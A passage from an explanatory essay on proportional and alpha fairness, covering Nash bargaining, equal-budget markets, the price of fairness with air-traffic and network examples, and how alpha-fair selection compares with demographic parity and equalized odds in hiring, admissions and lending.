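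The rich person would get 50 by giving in and 80 by winning, so holding out is worthwhile if the risk of ending with nothing is below 1 − 50/80, or 37.5 percent. The poor person would get a utility of √20 = 4.47 by giving in and √50 = 7.07 by winning, so the limit is 36.8 percent. The poor person concedes because this limit is lower. Comparing the limits is equivalent to comparing the product of the two people's utilities under each proposal, which is 354 for the poor person's and 358 for the rich person's. The person whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, so concessions lead towards the largest product.

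*The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected-Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) also derives the same result, from a single decision by each party based on beliefs about what the other will do. Having so many derivations makes the result more credible as a prediction about rational, self-interested people with equal bargaining power.

### Whether such a bargain is fair

The negotiation between the rich and poor person shows why a good prediction of a bargain can be a poor standard of fairness. Nash's solution maximizes (100 − x)√x, which gives the poor person x = $33.33. In this model, the poor person gets less because each further dollar matters less to them than the last, which also makes them more averse to gambling. An impartial judge might not consider this a reason to give them a smaller share, and might even consider it a reason to give them a larger one. Kıbrıs reports that,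 in general, a party does better under Nash's solution when its opponent is more risk-averse. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises the poor person's share only to $38.20.

Impatience has a similar effect. In Rubinstein's game, if each round of waiting reduces the value by 1 percent for one player and 2 percent for the other, the more patient player gets about two-thirds, whoever goes first. Someone who needs the money for this month's rent might well be the less patient one.

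The fallback can matter even more. If each person's utility equals the money they receive and both get nothing if they fail to agree, each gets $50 of the $100. If one would instead get $40 without an agreement and the other nothing, they split only the remaining $60 equally and end up with $70 and $30. Chen and Hooker raise this objection to bargaining arguments in general. An unfair starting point can lead to an unfair result, even if rational bargaining from a fair starting point always gives a fair one.

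Bluffing could reduce the penalty for risk aversion. Kıbrıs explains that under Nash's rule, each party does best to act as close to risk-neutral as they credibly can, and for a single good this leads to equal division. The poor person would then get $50, but only if the other party cannot tell how badly they need the money.

Some philosophers have tried to base a social contract on bargaining theory. Michael Moehler argues that ordinary self-interested rationality, with plausible assumptions about human nature, supports a modified version of Nash's solution (abstract in Virginia Tech's *PPE research Moehler publishes on the Nash bargaining solution*, 2015). He contrasts this with Edward McClennen's theory, in which bargainers choose the most egalitarian of the efficient outcomes that improve on the state of nature. Moehler replies that moral considerations already constrain McClennen's bargainers.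 If so, the extra equality comes from moral assumptions about the bargainers, not from rational bargaining.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* cites a suggestion that moral principles are social contracts that evolved to maximise the product of utilities. If true, this would help explain why proportional fairness appeals to people, but a norm that evolved among parties of unequal strength could reflect that inequality. The bargaining arguments are most persuasive where the parties actually negotiate, and do so from comparable positions, but applicants for a bank's loans do not negotiate with each other.

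### A market with equal budgets

Another argument uses a market instead of a negotiation. Suppose everyone gets the same amount of artificial money and buys the bundle they like best, and prices adjust until people want to buy exactly what is available. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that with linear utilities, such a market maximises the sum of the logarithms of utilities, weighted by budgets. When budgets are equal, the weights are equal too, so the resulting allocation is proportionally fair.

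Suppose Dana and Eli share a computer for an hour in the morning and an hour in the evening. Dana values the morning hour at 4 and the evening hour at 1, while Eli values them at 3 and 1. If Dana gets a fraction x of the morning and Eli gets everything else, their utilities are 4x and 4 − 3x. The product is largest at x = 2/3, which gives Dana 2.67 and Eli 2.

A market gives the same allocation if Dana and Eli each have a budget of 1 and the prices are 1.5 for the morning and 0.5 for the evening. Dana gets more value per unit of money from the morning, so Dana spends the whole budget on two-thirds of it. Eli gets equal value per unit of money from both hours, so buying the remaining third of the morning and all of the evening is as good as anything else he could afford.

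This works in general because we can set each good's price at the amount that one more unit would add to the logarithm of its buyer's utility. If a unit is worth v to a buyer with utility u, this price is v/u. The buyer's total spending is then the value of everything they buy, divided by u. With linear utility, that value is u, so every buyer spends 1.

The result is fair because everyone has the same budget. Anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it, so nobody envies anyone else. Max-min fairness can produce envy. It would give Dana four-sevenths of the morning and both people a utility of 2.29, but Dana would value Eli's bundle at 2.71. However, ruling out envy does not always single out α = 1. Here, neither person would envy the other if Dana got anywhere from 62.5 to 66.7 percent of the morning and Eli got the rest of the time. Lan's article mentions a result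 under which the equal-budget market gives the only efficient and envy-free allocation, but that result requires a continuum of people with sufficiently diverse preferences.

The argument also requires that the goods be divisible, that people take prices as fixed, and that doubling everything a person receives doubles their utility. The last condition allows some nonlinear utilities, but a positive baseline violates it. Suppose Eli begins with a utility of 2 from another source. The product of utilities is then 4x(6 − 3x), which is largest when Dana gets the whole morning. At the corresponding prices, Dana spends 1 and Eli spends 1/3. Proportional fairness now matches a market in which Eli has a third of Dana's budget, so the claim that it treats them as equals no longer holds.

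Even where the conditions hold, it is debatable whether equal budgets are fair, because they give people the same purchasing power regardless of need. In the nurse example, a patient in severe pain and one in mild pain could each buy five hours of care. Someone who thinks the patient in severe pain should get more will want to give that patient a larger budget, which results in a weighted form of proportional fairness. The argument also gives little support to using proportional fairness to choose people for loans or interviews, because those places are indivisible and the applicants usually have positive baselines.

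### Axioms for the whole family

*An axiomatic theory of fairness in network resource allocation* (Lan, Kao and colleagues, 2010) gives five axioms for a measure of fairness. Four of them require that the measure vary continuously with the allocation, respond in a regular way when everyone's amount grows by the same factor, barely change when one more user joins a very large group of equals, and not rate giving everything to one of two users as fairer than an equal split.

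The remaining axiom, partition, requires that an allocation's fairness can be calculated by dividing the users into groups, measuring fairness between the groups' totals, and combining this with an average of the fairness inside each group. According to *Operational Research* (2023), the derivation of alpha fairness depends largely on this axiom.

The axioms do not specify what kind of average to use, and *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) explains that each admissible choice generates its own measure. A family of averages based on powers leads to the alpha-fair functions for every positive α, as well as to Jain's index and entropy, so the axioms also allow measures outside the alpha-fair family.

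Some of these measures, like the Gini index, depend only on how people divide the total and ignore its size. Alpha-fair functions combine the two considerations. If S is the sum of everyone's amounts, then for α other than 1,

x_1^(1−α) + … + x_n^(1−α) = S^(1−α) × [(x_1/S)^(1−α) + … + (x_n/S)^(1−α)].

The term in brackets depends only on the shares, and the term before it only on the total. At α = 1, taking logarithms separates them into a sum:

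log x_1 + … + log x_n = n log S + log(x_1/S) + … + log(x_n/S).

The balance between the two considerations depends on α. Suppose one allocation gives two users 1 and 4 units, and another gives them 2 each. At α = 0.5 the unequal allocation scores higher, by 6 to 5.66. At α = 2 the equal allocation scores higher, by −1 to −1.25. At α = 1 they tie, because the two users' amounts multiply to 4 in both allocations. The axioms of Lan and colleagues are compatible with all three rankings.

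## What it costs in total benefit, and why practitioners choose it by default

Nash's argument and the market argument hold only under conditions that many allocations do not meet, and the axioms for the whole family do not determine α. Practitioners also have reasons for choosing α = 1 that do not depend on these arguments or axioms. One is that proportional fairness helps the worse-off without giving up too much total benefit. The loss depends on the number of people and on how much their best possible outcomes differ.

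### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total utility that a fair rule gives up. In the two-link network, the largest total is 2. Proportional fairness yields 1.67, a loss of 16.7 percent, and max-min fairness yields 1.5, a loss of 25 percent.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, build on two bounds that they had published in 2011. The bounds assume that any mixture of two feasible allocations is feasible. They also assume that everyone has the same best achievable utility, which is what a person would get if the allocation served that person alone. With n people, the price of fairness is then at most

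1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

The cases with the largest losses show where these formulas come from. Suppose that x of the n people are cheap to serve, because each reaches a utility of 1 with only 1/x of the supply, while each of the others needs the whole supply to reach 1. Serving only the cheap people gives the largest total, which is x. Proportional fairness gives everyone 1/n of the supply, just as it gave the two workers equal machine time. Each cheap person then has a utility of x/n and each expensive person has 1/n, so the share of the largest total that remains is

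x/n + 1/x − 1/n.

This share is smallest at x = √n, which gives the first bound. Under max-min fairness, everyone gets a utility of 1/(n + 1 − x), and the remaining share is smallest at x = (n + 1)/2.

| Number of people | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case | Max-min fairness, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
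| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The exact figures follow from *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025), which shows that the 2011 bound for proportional fairness is slightly too high unless √n is a whole number. With three people, the worst case has two who take few resources to serve and one who takes more. The two-link network is such a case, since the long flow needs both links and each short flow needs only one. This network, which researchers often use to illustrate both rules, is therefore as unfavourable to them as any three-person case under these assumptions.

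In the 100-person case where proportional fairness loses 81 percent of the total utility, the largest total comes from giving ten people a utility of 1 each and the other ninety nothing. Proportional fairness gives the ten people 0.1 each and the ninety 0.01 each. Whether that loss is too large depends on how bad it is to be left with nothing, which the price of fairness does not measure.

The assumption of equal best utilities matters a great deal. In the machine example, where one worker could produce 10 units in the hour and the other 1, proportional fairness loses 45 percent of the maximum total output and max-min fairness loses 82 percent. Both losses are far above the table's figures for two people. But if we measure each worker's output as a fraction of what that worker could produce in a full hour, every division of the hour has the same total, so neither rule loses anything. Proportional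 fairness gives each worker 30 minutes on either scale, so the choice of units changes its measured loss but not the allocation. *Tight Bounds* says such rescaling is acceptable when the numbers only represent each person's own preferences, but not when they stand for years of life, minutes of delay or money.

Kelly's test limits the loss in total utility even when people's best utilities differ. Under the test, if each person's utility in any alternative is divided by their utility under proportional fairness, the ratios add up to at most n, the number of people. No ratio is negative, so none exceeds n, and proportional fairness gives everyone at least 1/n of what they would get from the allocation with the largest total. The loss is therefore at most 1 − 1/n of that total, or 50 percent for two people.

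No value of α above 1 limits the loss in this way. If the faster worker could produce 1,000 units an hour instead of 10, proportional fairness would still produce half of the largest possible total, but α = 2 would produce only about 3 percent of it. Proportional fairness is thus the most egalitarian member of the family whose loss stays below a fixed limit however unequal people's productivity is. This is a better argument for α = 1 than saying that its losses are moderate, although it matters only to someone who thinks totals across people are meaningful.

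### Worst cases and measured losses

Bertsimas and colleagues (2012) extended the analysis to every positive α, again assuming equal best utilities. As the number of people, n, grows, the share of total benefit that remains in the worst case shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). This rate is 1/√n for proportional fairness, n^(−2/3) for α = 2 and 1/n for max-min fairness.

They compared these worst cases with a model of US air traffic. When bad weather reduces capacity, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides which flights wait, and its practice was to follow the order of the original schedule. The model covered about 4,000 flights a day by four airlines at 54 airports. An airline's utility was the delay it would save compared with the FAA's practice, so that practice gave every airline zero utility. The table gives the losses for 13 May 2005, calculated from the paper's totals.

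| α | Worst case for four people | Loss, counting flights' delay | Loss, counting passengers' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.3% | 5.0% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 6.6% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 7.6% | 26.8% |
| infinity | 36.0% | 8.5% | 30.9% |

In the model, the schedule that most reduced total flight delay saved 4,230 minutes, but more than half of that went to one airline and another saved nothing. The proportionally fair schedule saved 3,952.5 minutes, about 7% less, and saved each airline at least 892.5 minutes.

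The losses were about three times as large when the model counted passengers' delay. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so favouring them saved more passenger time. The airlines' best achievable utilities were unequal, so the table's worst cases do not apply. A more general bound in the same paper limits the loss from proportional fairness to 37 percent with that ratio. On the second day, 27 July 2006, proportional fairness lost 5.2 percent when the model counted flights' delay and 21.3 percent when it counted passengers' delay.

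Evidence from other applications is mixed. *Tight Bounds* cites research on heart transplants in the United States, where proportional fairness reduced total benefit less than max-min fairness did, and on kidney exchange, where fairness reduced it only slightly. But in the simulated 5G network with fading, proportional fairness carried 40 percent less data than always serving the users with the best channels. "Moderate" describes the loss accurately when the parties are few and similar, like four large airlines, but not when some phones have far better signals than others.

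### Which practical reasons favour α = 1

Practitioners often choose the rule because it is easy to compute. The sum of logarithms is concave, so if the good is divisible and mixtures are feasible, standard software can find the best allocation, and only one set of utilities is best. The same is true for every other finite α above zero, so these properties favor the rule only over α = 0, which can produce ties, and max-min fairness, which needs further steps to decide what everyone above the minimum gets.

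Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024) describe an apparent exception in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*. They study a company that buys electricity for a group of users at a price that rises with the total. Each user's utility is the value of their electricity minus their payment, so it depends on how much everyone else uses, and mixtures of feasible utilities are not always feasible. They prove that, for quadratic value functions, the company can still choose the total and the individual amounts by solving one concave problem if α is 0, 1 or infinity.

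Their method of proof covers more values of α than that list, which would make α = 1 the only convenient compromise. Each user's utility is the amount of electricity multiplied by the average surplus per unit. Raising this product to the power 1 − α and dividing by 1 − α gives a concave function for every α of at least 1/2 except 1, where the logarithm is used instead. Ease of computation is therefore no reason to prefer α = 1 to 0.5 or 2.

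Other values of α also have simple local rules. Like the base station's ranking, a sender's rule only needs an exponent, so a sender facing a total price of m can set its rate to (w/m)^(1/α) instead of w/m. Avoiding the exponent is a small advantage of α = 1. It has larger advantages when users pay for their weights or divide them among several flows, but these matter only in networks that use such weights.

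Another attraction of proportional fairness is that it gives everyone something when goods are divisible, baselines are zero, and some feasible allocation does so. Every α above zero has this property under the same conditions, because the slope of the welfare function, 1/x^α, is infinite at zero, so giving a little to a person who has nothing always increases welfare. With positive baselines, no value of α guarantees that everyone receives something. For example, the worker who started with three units of finished work got no machine time under proportional fairness.

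When goods are indivisible, α = 1 does differ from lower values in how it treats a utility of zero. If α is below 1, a utility of zero adds zero to the score, and large enough gains for others can make up for it. If α is 1 or higher, it adds minus infinity, which no gains for others can offset. Someone who wants the lowest α that completely rules out zeros therefore has a reason to choose 1.

When every possible allocation leaves someone with zero, this strictness makes them all score minus infinity, so the rule can't rank them. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Optical Networks under Tidal Traffic* (2020), Panayiotou and Ellinas assign blocks of frequencies to connections and replace zero with a small positive number ε. Suppose that serving a seventh connection at 2 percent of its demand would cut the other six from their full demand to half. At α = 1, serving it gives a product of 0.02 ×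 0.5⁶, or about 0.0003, and refusing it gives ε. The operator would therefore refuse the connection if ε is 0.001 and serve it if ε is 0.0001, even though ε was introduced to keep the formula working.

Moderate losses are usually a reason to choose an even lower α. In the air traffic data, α = 0.5 lost less total benefit than α = 1 by either measure of delay, and still reduced every airline's delay. The ceiling of 1 − 1/n is an argument only against raising α above 1.

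Proportional fairness sets α to 1, and that choice needs defending even though people sometimes treat the rule as if it had no parameter. Writing the rule as a sum of logarithms leaves α out of the formula, but so does maximising the total or the minimum. The advantage of α = 1 is that it is easy to explain, because it counts equal percentage gains equally whatever units people use. Chen and Hooker object that α in general has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which makes it hard to say what value suits a given problem, but this objection has less force at α = 1 than at 0.7 or 2.3.

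The last reason is that researchers can compare their results with earlier work more easily if they use the same value. *DECAF* (2025), which trains software to give a resource to one of five agents at each step, uses α = 1 in its alpha-fairness experiments and describes the resulting rule as popular. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which concerns several different agents learning together, describes α = 1 as "known to well-balance overall performance and fairness". But comparability would be just as good a reason to use α = 2 if earlier researchers had settled on that, and each new paper that follows the convention strengthens it without adding evidence that the value is right.

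### Choosing α openly

Testing the claim that α = 1 strikes a good balance requires a measure of what the worse-off lose. Bertsimas and colleagues use what they call the price of efficiency, the percentage by which the smallest utility falls short of what max-min fairness would achieve.

For four people with equal maximum utilities, proportional fairness loses at most 25 percent of the maximum total utility, but it can leave the worst-off person with up to 56 percent less than max-min fairness would (the price of efficiency). The 56 percent loss occurs when three people each need a quarter of the supply to reach a utility of 1 and the fourth needs all of it. Proportional fairness then gives the first three a utility of 1 and the fourth 0.25, whereas max-min fairness would give everyone 0.57. The two worst-case losses are roughly equal at α = 2, at about 30 percent each. By this standard,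 proportional fairness (α = 1) protects the total more than it protects the worst-off person.

α = 1 does better in the air traffic data than in the worst case. On 13 May 2005, measured by flight delay, it lost 6.6 percent of the total saving and 7.8 percent of the smallest saving, while α = 2 lost 7.6 and 3.9 percent. Either choice seems reasonable, and which one counts as balanced depends on whether one looks at the worst case or at that day.

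Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that managers choose α from such curves. A manager could limit the loss of total utility and be as fair as that limit allows, or limit the loss to the worst-off and be as efficient as that limit allows. With four people, limiting the worst-case loss to the worst-off to 20 percent gives an α of about 3. For a 20 percent limit on the worst-case loss of total utility, the paper's formula gives an α of about 0.6, although the paper suggests about 1 in one place and about 0.5 in another. They think values between roughly 0.5 and 2 are worth considering with four people, and argue that outside that range a manager might as well use one of the extremes.

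They recommend using worst cases instead of past data because the airlines would argue about which past days to include. Agreeing on α in advance also prevents a manager from trying several values and keeping the one that most benefits a favoured party. These are reasons to announce a value early, but they don't help choose it. Relying on worst cases leads to cautious choices. A manager who chose α = 0.5 to keep the loss below 20 percent would have lost only 5 percent, measured by flights, and even max-min fairness would have stayed within the limit.

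Stakeholders could also choose α by stating the exchange rate they would accept. If they would let someone lose three units so that a person half as well off can gain one, that implies α = 1.58. If they would accept a loss of five units for the same gain to a person a quarter as well off, that implies α = 1.16. No single value of α fits both judgments, and using a default would have hidden this mismatch with the formula.

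Chen and Hooker prefer a parameter in the same units as utility. They build on a 2012 proposal by Hooker and Williams in which a number, Δ, specifies how close to the lowest utility someone must be to deserve priority. Choosing Δ still requires judgment, but a hospital committee may find a gap of two years of life easier to understand and discuss than an exponent.

Another approach is to calculate several allocations and publish the effects of each. Panayiotou and Ellinas do this for a range of α values, reporting measures such as refused connections and expected unserved traffic so that the network operator can choose. In their tests on a model of Deutsche Telekom's network, approximating max-min fairness reduced expected unserved traffic by up to 80 percent compared with maximising the total. They also found that the most equal division of frequencies did not necessarily give users the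 most equal service, which the value of α alone would not have shown.

Some recent research also varies the degree of fairness. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) studies people who want to change an unfavourable automated decision and need help from providers with limited capacity. In one test, moving from maximising the total to a strongly egalitarian setting reduced total welfare by only 3.4 percent. The paper's fairness parameter is also called α but runs in the opposite direction, so α = 1 means maximising the total, not proportional fairness. *Fair Prophets* (2026) studies decisions that someone must make before seeing later options, and covers the whole alpha-fair family.

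*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) covers three families of rules, each running from maximising the total to favouring the worst-off. The first, power means, includes proportional fairness. In the second, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes how allocations are ranked, whereas under proportional fairness it can. That would suit a decision maker who has no good way to set the zero for baseline utilities. The third weights people according to how their utility ranks. Choosing α therefore presupposes a decision to use the alpha-fair family.

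Publishing several results does not settle which one to use. An operator who has to schedule a phone every millisecond cannot consult people each time, but a bank or a hospital could choose its rule once, with the affected people involved, and show them what α = 0.5, 1 and 2 would each have done in past cases. Choosing α = 1 needs little defence if the allocations barely differ, but precedent is a poor reason for choosing it if they differ a lot.

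### How much the "industrial benchmark" claim supports

Chen and colleagues cite no source for their phrase "something of an industrial benchmark". They also call proportional fairness the "most widely defended and applied variety" of alpha fairness and refer to applications in telecommunications and other engineering fields. In 2020, two of the three had named bandwidth allocation and traffic signal timing as frequent uses. Together with the evidence from base stations, these statements show that the rule is a common reference point in network engineering. They are not a survey of industry, and they do not show that banks or employers use the rule to select people.

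The distinction matters because Chen and colleagues use α = 1 as their benchmark. They find that a value below 1 is often enough to produce equal selection rates, and infer that equal rates represent a rather modest degree of fairness. Their calculation doesn't depend on what engineers do, but calling the result modest assumes that 1 is the normal level. Someone who thought 0.5 was the right level could accept every number in the paper and still call equal rates demanding.

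The wide use of proportional fairness in phone networks is some evidence that it works there, since thousands of engineers would probably have noticed if it regularly left phones without service. They judged it by throughput, delay and ease of implementation, for users who share a channel many times a second and whose luck tends to even out. A mortgage applicant, by contrast, may get one decision in ten years. The engineers also had no reason to ask whether an applicant's baseline utility reflects past discrimination, or whether a larger need should count for more than a larger percentage gain.

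The FAA's rule shows that acceptance is weak evidence that a rule serves those it affects well. Rationing by schedule was standard practice, and Bertsimas and colleagues note that people in the industry considered it fair. Yet in their model, proportional fairness would have reduced delays for all four airlines on both days, whether one counts flights or passengers.

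## Selecting people: when proportional fairness gives the disadvantaged group more places

Banks, employers and universities often have to choose a limited number of people, and they usually check whether their choices are fair by comparing percentages across groups, such as the share of applicants from each group who get a loan. Chen and colleagues argue that these checks leave out how acceptance or rejection affects the applicants, and that different checks often conflict, with no agreed reason to prefer one over another. They therefore start with a social welfare function, find the selection that maximizes it, and only then compare the groups.

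### Ranking people by what selection adds

There are n people and m places. Person i has a baseline utility b_i and would gain a_i from a place. Let x_i be 1 if person i gets a place and 0 if not, so that person i's utility is a_i x_i + b_i. At α = 1, the alpha-fair selection is the one that maximises

log(a_1 x_1 + b_1) + … + log(a_n x_n + b_n)

with exactly m of the x_i equal to 1. For other values of α, the formula from the alpha-fair family replaces the logarithm.

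There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people out of 100, but nobody has to search through them. If no one had a place, each person would contribute log b_i to the score. Giving person i a place changes that contribution to log(a_i + b_i) and leaves everyone else's alone. The score therefore rises by

Δ_i = log(a_i + b_i) − log b_i = log(1 + a_i/b_i),

or, when α is not 1, by

Δ_i = [(a_i + b_i)^(1−α) − b_i^(1−α)]/(1−α).

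The total score is a constant plus the Δ_i of everyone selected, so the best choice is the m people with the largest Δ_i. If a selection left out someone with a larger Δ_i than someone it included, swapping the two would raise the score. This is the paper's first theorem, and it holds whether or not the people belong to groups.

At α = 0, Δ_i equals a_i, so the rule ranks people by how much they would gain. At α = 1, it ranks them by a_i/b_i, their gain as a fraction of what they already have. In the earlier example, proportional fairness therefore gave the undivided hour to the faster worker, whose utility would rise by 200 percent, compared with 100 percent for the slower worker.

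Suppose one applicant has a baseline utility of 10 and would gain 4, and another has a baseline of 2 and would gain 2. Maximising total utility selects the first, but proportional fairness selects the second, whose utility would double while the first applicant's would rise by 40 percent. At α = 0.5 the two are almost tied, with a Δ of 1.16 for the first and 1.17 for the second.

A low baseline is not enough for selection at α = 1. A third applicant with a baseline of 1 and a gain of 0.1 would rank last, because the gain is only 10 percent. At α = 5 this applicant would rank first, because the rule then gives far more weight to small improvements at the bottom than to large ones higher up.

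If selection would harm someone, a_i is negative, and so is Δ_i for every α. The rule therefore selects such people only after everyone who would benefit.

### Two groups and a common cut-off

The rule's effect on groups is hard to see when every person has a separate a_i and b_i, so Chen and colleagues simplify. They give every member of the protected group the same baseline, b, and everyone else a higher baseline, B. Selection benefits are spread evenly between a_min and a_max in the protected group, and between A_min and A_max among everyone else.

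Because baselines within a group are equal, the rule works down each group from the largest benefit. Once it has selected a fraction s of the protected group, the last person it took has a benefit of

a(s) = (1 − s) a_max + s a_min.

For people outside the protected group, the same formula with capital letters gives A(S), the benefit of the last person selected when their selection rate is S. If the protected group is a fraction β of the population and the overall selection rate is σ, the two groups' rates must satisfy (1 − β)S + βs = σ.

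Imagine filling the places one at a time, always with the person whose Δ is largest. Usually the rule draws on both groups, and when the places run out, the last person from each group has almost exactly the same Δ. At α = 1 this common cut-off means that

a(s)/b = A(S)/B.

The other possibility is that all of one group's candidates outrank all of the other's. The higher-ranked group then gets places until all its candidates have one or no places remain. The paper's second theorem gives the selection rates in each case.

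The cut-off also shows when proportional fairness favours the protected group. Start from equal selection rates, with a fraction σ of each group selected. If the last protected person's percentage gain is larger than the last other person's, moving a place to the protected group raises the score. The protected group therefore has the higher selection rate when

a(σ)/A(σ) > b/B.

If protected people start with half as much as everyone else, proportional fairness can give them more places than equal selection rates would. It does so when the marginal protected person would gain more than half as much from a place as the marginal person outside the group. The protected person's gain can therefore be the smaller of the two.

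Chen and colleagues apply the model to three situations.

| Situation | Benefits, protected group | Benefits, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| University admission | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Mortgages | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

In the interview case, protected applicants gain somewhat less on average because their qualifications are less obvious and employers are less likely to hire them. In the university case, some talented applicants from poor families would gain more than anyone else. In the mortgage case, a third of the protected group would be worse off with a loan, because they might fail to repay it and lose their home.

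### Selection rates when 60 percent get a place

The paper assumes that 50 percent of the protected group, 65 percent of everyone else and 60 percent of the whole population are qualified, which implies that the protected group is a third of the population. With illustrative baselines of B = 1 and b = 0.5, the two groups have equal selection rates in the interview case at α = 0.84, close to the 0.833 that Chen and colleagues report. Baselines of B = 2 and b = 1 fit about as well, at 0.82, so we can't tell from the paper's figure which baselines are right. In the mortgage case, b has to be slightly above 0.5 to keep the worst-affected borrower's utility positive, but this barely changes the results.

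Suppose 3,000 people apply for 1,800 interviews, and 1,000 of them belong to the protected group. The benefits at the margin are A(S) = 1.5 − S and a(s) = 1 − 0.8s. Since b is half of B, the common cut-off requires

1.5 − S = 2(1 − 0.8s),

and the number of places requires 2S/3 + s/3 = 0.6. The solution is s = 66.7 percent and S = 56.7 percent, or 667 protected applicants and 1,133 others. The last person selected from either group gains 93 percent of their baseline, which is 0.467 for the protected applicant and 0.933 for the other.

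A rule that maximises total utility would apply the same absolute cut-off to everyone, a gain of 0.754. It would select 308 protected applicants (30.8 percent) and 1,492 others (74.6 percent). Compared with that rule, proportional fairness moves 359 places to the protected group and lowers total utility by 1.9 percent. The protected group's average utility rises from 0.77 to 0.99, and the others' falls from 1.84 to 1.69. The protected group is still much worse off on average, even though its members now have a better chance of an interview than the others.

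The next table gives selection rates for all three situations, with the protected group first.

| Situation | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α at which rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 30.8% and 74.6% | 66.7% and 56.7% | 100% and 40% | 0.84 |
| University | 49.5% and 65.3% | 84% and 48% | 100% and 40% | 0.31 |
| Mortgages | 25.7% and 77.1% | 44.6% and 67.7% | 58.1% and 61.0% | 2.25 |

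Proportional fairness favours the protected group most in the university case, because that group's strongest applicants gain more than anyone else and start with less. The exception is mortgages, where it approves fewer protected applicants than equal approval rates would, though still many more than maximising the total would. The reason is that if the bank approved 60 percent of each group, the last borrower approved from the protected group would gain 0.1, or 20 percent of their baseline, while the last from the other group would gain 0.7, or 70 percent.

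The exception also depends on how many loans there are. Here are the results for other overall selection rates, with α = 1 and the same baselines.

| Overall rate | Interviews | University | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.7% and 16.7% | 75% and 0% | 36.5% and 19.2% |
| 60% | 66.7% and 56.7% | 84% and 48% | 44.6% and 67.7% |
| 80% | 81.0% and 79.5% | 89.1% and 75.4% | 49.2% and 95.4% |

When the bank can lend to only a quarter of applicants, proportional fairness approves a larger share of the protected group than of other applicants, even in the mortgage case. The borrowers who might lose their homes are at the bottom of the ranking, so a bank making few loans does not reach them. Once the bank approves more than 40 percent of applicants, the protected group's approval rate falls below that of the others. In the interview case, the switch happens at 83 percent. So harm to some protected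 people lowers their group's rate below everyone else's only if the bank lends to enough people to reach applicants who would gain little.

The 25 percent row also contains the most extreme result, in which the university gives every place to the protected group. Many people who like proportional fairness for bandwidth might hesitate to accept this, especially because every applicant outside the protected group would gain at least 0.5 from a place, while the last protected applicant admitted gains only 0.4.

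### Demographic parity

A selection has demographic parity when both groups have the same selection rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that this measure has a practical advantage because it doesn't require knowing who was really qualified. An auditor needs only each person's group and the decision.

According to Chen and colleagues' third theorem, an alpha-fair selection has demographic parity only if the last person selected from each group has the same Δ when both groups have the same selection rate. For given benefits, baselines and overall selection rate, usually at most one value of α meets this condition.

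Chen and colleagues find that this value is typically well below 1, except when selection would harm some of the protected group. Someone who accepts α = 1 would then have to conclude that equal selection rates give the protected group too few places. The value rises with the overall selection rate, because selecting more people at equal rates reaches members of the protected group who gain less. It is lower for universities than for interviews. Chen and colleagues explain that rejection by a university greatly harms the most talented poor applicants, and maximising total utility already takes that harm into account, so less extra weight on the worse-off is enough to justify equal rates.

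In the mortgage case, no value of α gives equal rates if the bank approves more than two-thirds of applicants. If it approved 80 percent of each group, the last protected borrower would lose 0.2 by getting the loan, and the bank could instead lend to others who would gain. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that alpha fairness "never endorses harmful choices" holds only while enough people would benefit to fill the places. The model requires the bank to make a set number of loans, whereas a real bank could leave the money unlent. If the required number exceeded 89 percent of applicants, some loans would have to go to people they would harm.

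Demographic parity can also be unattainable for the opposite reason. In the university case with a 25 percent admission rate, maximising total utility admits 32.9 percent of the protected group and 21.1 percent of everyone else. Raising α moves more places to the protected group, so no α of zero or more gives equal rates. The same is true whenever the university admits fewer than 40 percent. This follows from the benefits alone, for any baselines with b below B. In these cases, equal rates would give the disadvantaged group fewer places than maximising total utility, which takes no account of fairness. This is better evidence against treating demographic parity as a general standard than the comparison with α = 1, because it does not depend on any view about how much extra weight the worse-off deserve.

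None of this refutes someone who wants equal selection rates for reasons other than welfare. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may want demographic parity to compensate for past discrimination, and a formula based only on people's utilities after the decision cannot represent that aim directly.

### Equalized odds

Equalized odds, as *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) defines it, requires both groups to have the same selection rate among qualified people and the same selection rate among unqualified people. Chen and colleagues use only the first requirement, which is called equality of opportunity.

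Decision-makers usually learn whether somebody is qualified only afterwards, when a borrower repays the loan or an employer hires the interviewee. They may never find out for rejected applicants, so this measure is harder to check than demographic parity.

Equalized odds has a welfare justification in a special case. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that equalized odds is equivalent to giving equally qualified people the same expected utility in both groups, provided that each outcome is worth the same to members of either group and that selection makes some difference to them. Under the first condition, for example, a rejected applicant with savings would have to be as well off as one without. Chen and colleagues drop this condition by giving the groups different baselines, so in their model equal treatment of qualified people no longer means equal welfare.

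They assume that the qualified members of each group would benefit most from selection. With the qualification rates above, the share of qualified people who get a place is then s/0.5 in the protected group and S/0.65 among everyone else, each capped at 1.

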